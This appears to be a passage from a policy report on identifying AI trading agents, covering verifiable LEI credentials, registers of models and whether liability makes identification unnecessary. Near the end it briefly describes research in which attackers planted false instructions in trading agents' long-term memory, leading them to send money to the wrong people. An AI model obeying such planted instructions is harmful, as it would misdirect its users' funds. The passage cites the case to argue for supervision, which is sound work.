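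*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a particular chat session, an ID linked to information that others could check. An aircraft's registration similarly identifies one particular Boeing 747 and lets people look up facts about others of the same type. Chan considered IDs most justified where AI systems could have a large effect on the world, such as in financial transactions.

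*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that IDs could also link each action to the agent's user, its developer and the organisation that deployed it. It adds that governments could use the IDs to compile statistics on where agents operate. For trading, such statistics could replace some of the guesswork in surveys.

#### Proving who authorised an agent

One way to build such IDs would be to extend the LEI. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the LEI system, has developed a digital version called the verifiable LEI. According to DIACC's *Spotlight on GLEIF* (2026), it lets other organisations electronically check the identity, role and authority of a person acting for a company. GLEIF (2026) has explored how the verifiable LEI could be used for payments by AI agents.

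GLEIF argues that an agent should carry proof of which organisation it acts for, what authority it has been given and the limits of that authority. Suppose the London manager's model sends orders directly to the bank. Its credential could show that it acts for the manager, that the chief investment officer authorised it, and that it may buy European shares in orders of up to £5 million. The bank could then automatically reject an order for £50 million. The bank would also know that an agent had sent the order, which it might not know today.

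The AFM's proposal that every trading agent should have a "sponsor-of-record" would need a technical method like this. *AGTP-LEI* (Hood, 2026), which is still a draft, sets out a possible design in which the chain of authority runs from a legal entity through its human officers to the agent. GLEIF describes Agent-Anchor, a system that attaches an organisation's credentials to an automated agent, as a prototype that nobody has yet deployed. GLEIF has an interest in wider use of LEIs, so its enthusiasm isn't independent evidence that the idea would work.

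#### What an agent's ID would miss

An agent's ID shows which agent placed an order, but someone or something else may have chosen the investment. If a committee picked a share and told an agent to buy it, the order would carry the agent's ID. In the New York family office, the model makes every choice but a person types in the orders, so they would carry no agent ID.

Brokers and exchanges would also have to require IDs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that this is easier on channels that only agents use than on channels open to other software and people. The connections that retail brokers have built for AI assistants are a good place to start, because almost everything that arrives through them comes from an AI application. Requiring IDs would be much harder on the ordinary systems that trading firms use to send orders, because a language model's order can look identical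 to one from a 20-year-old program. According to the paper, extending IDs to all software could be infeasible.

Criminals could steal agents' IDs, or use IDs to target particular agents and their users. A stolen ID might make a criminal's order appear to come from a pension fund's agent. Brokers would need a quick way to cancel IDs, as banks have for payment cards.

Regulators' databases would also need to change. British and EU trade reports identify a client's decision-maker only as an organisation or a human being, so a bank that received an AI agent's ID would have no field for it. In the US, the Consolidated Audit Trail stopped keeping customers' LEIs this year, and reintroducing them for agents would reverse a recent SEC decision.

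A regulated exchange could require an ID before accepting orders from an agent, but the crypto company could still trade from its wallet on any decentralised exchange that didn't require one.

### Does liability make identification unnecessary?

The broadest objection to all these remedies is that the law already holds someone responsible. If EQ0533 manipulates a share price, the French supervisor can act against the Paris firm whether EQ0533 is a language model or a spreadsheet. The firm could lose its capital and its licence, so it has good reason to control its model. This argument is convincing for most breaches by regulated firms, except offences that require proof of intent.

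The AFM also insists that firms remain fully accountable for their AI, but it wants to supervise well-governed AI systems more predictably and proportionately and look more closely at risky or opaque ones. To do that, it has to know which firms use which kind. This approach could also encourage honest reporting, because a firm with a well-documented model could benefit from disclosing it. If disclosure led only to more inspections, firms would have a reason to describe their models as ordinary software.

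Liability also does little about harm that doesn't involve a breach. Suppose 40 funds of £250 million each use the same model, and one morning its signals lead them all to sell a tenth of their holdings. Together they would sell £1 billion of shares, which might make prices fall sharply, but each fund would have made a lawful sale of £25 million. No fund could have prevented this by supervising its own model better, because none knew what the other 39 were using.

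Supervisors could spot some of this risk without identifying the model, by looking for funds that hold the same shares. But funds with different holdings might still react to news in the same way if they share a model. To test for this, supervisors would first need to know which funds use the model. They could then give it imaginary news stories and compare the advice it gives each fund.

The case for identification is strongest when a widely used model turns out to have a fault. The AFM describes research in which attackers planted false instructions in the long-term memory of crypto-trading agents. The agents could then transfer money to the wrong people while apparently following their original goals. If researchers found such a flaw in a popular trading agent, supervisors would want to warn every affected firm the same day. Even if firms are liable for what their agents do, supervisors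 would need to know which firms use the faulty one.

None of this requires a marker on every trade. An up-to-date register of models would be enough for a warning, and a yearly question would be enough to choose which funds to supervise more closely. The liability argument is therefore a good reason to keep identification requirements light, but not to drop them.

Liability is weakest for the crypto company. A director with £30,000 in savings can't compensate the victims of a company that trades £20 million, and might have taken the job without understanding the model at all. Investigators would still need to find out who profits from the model, who can change its instructions and who could switch it off, even if the company's trades were labelled as AI-driven.
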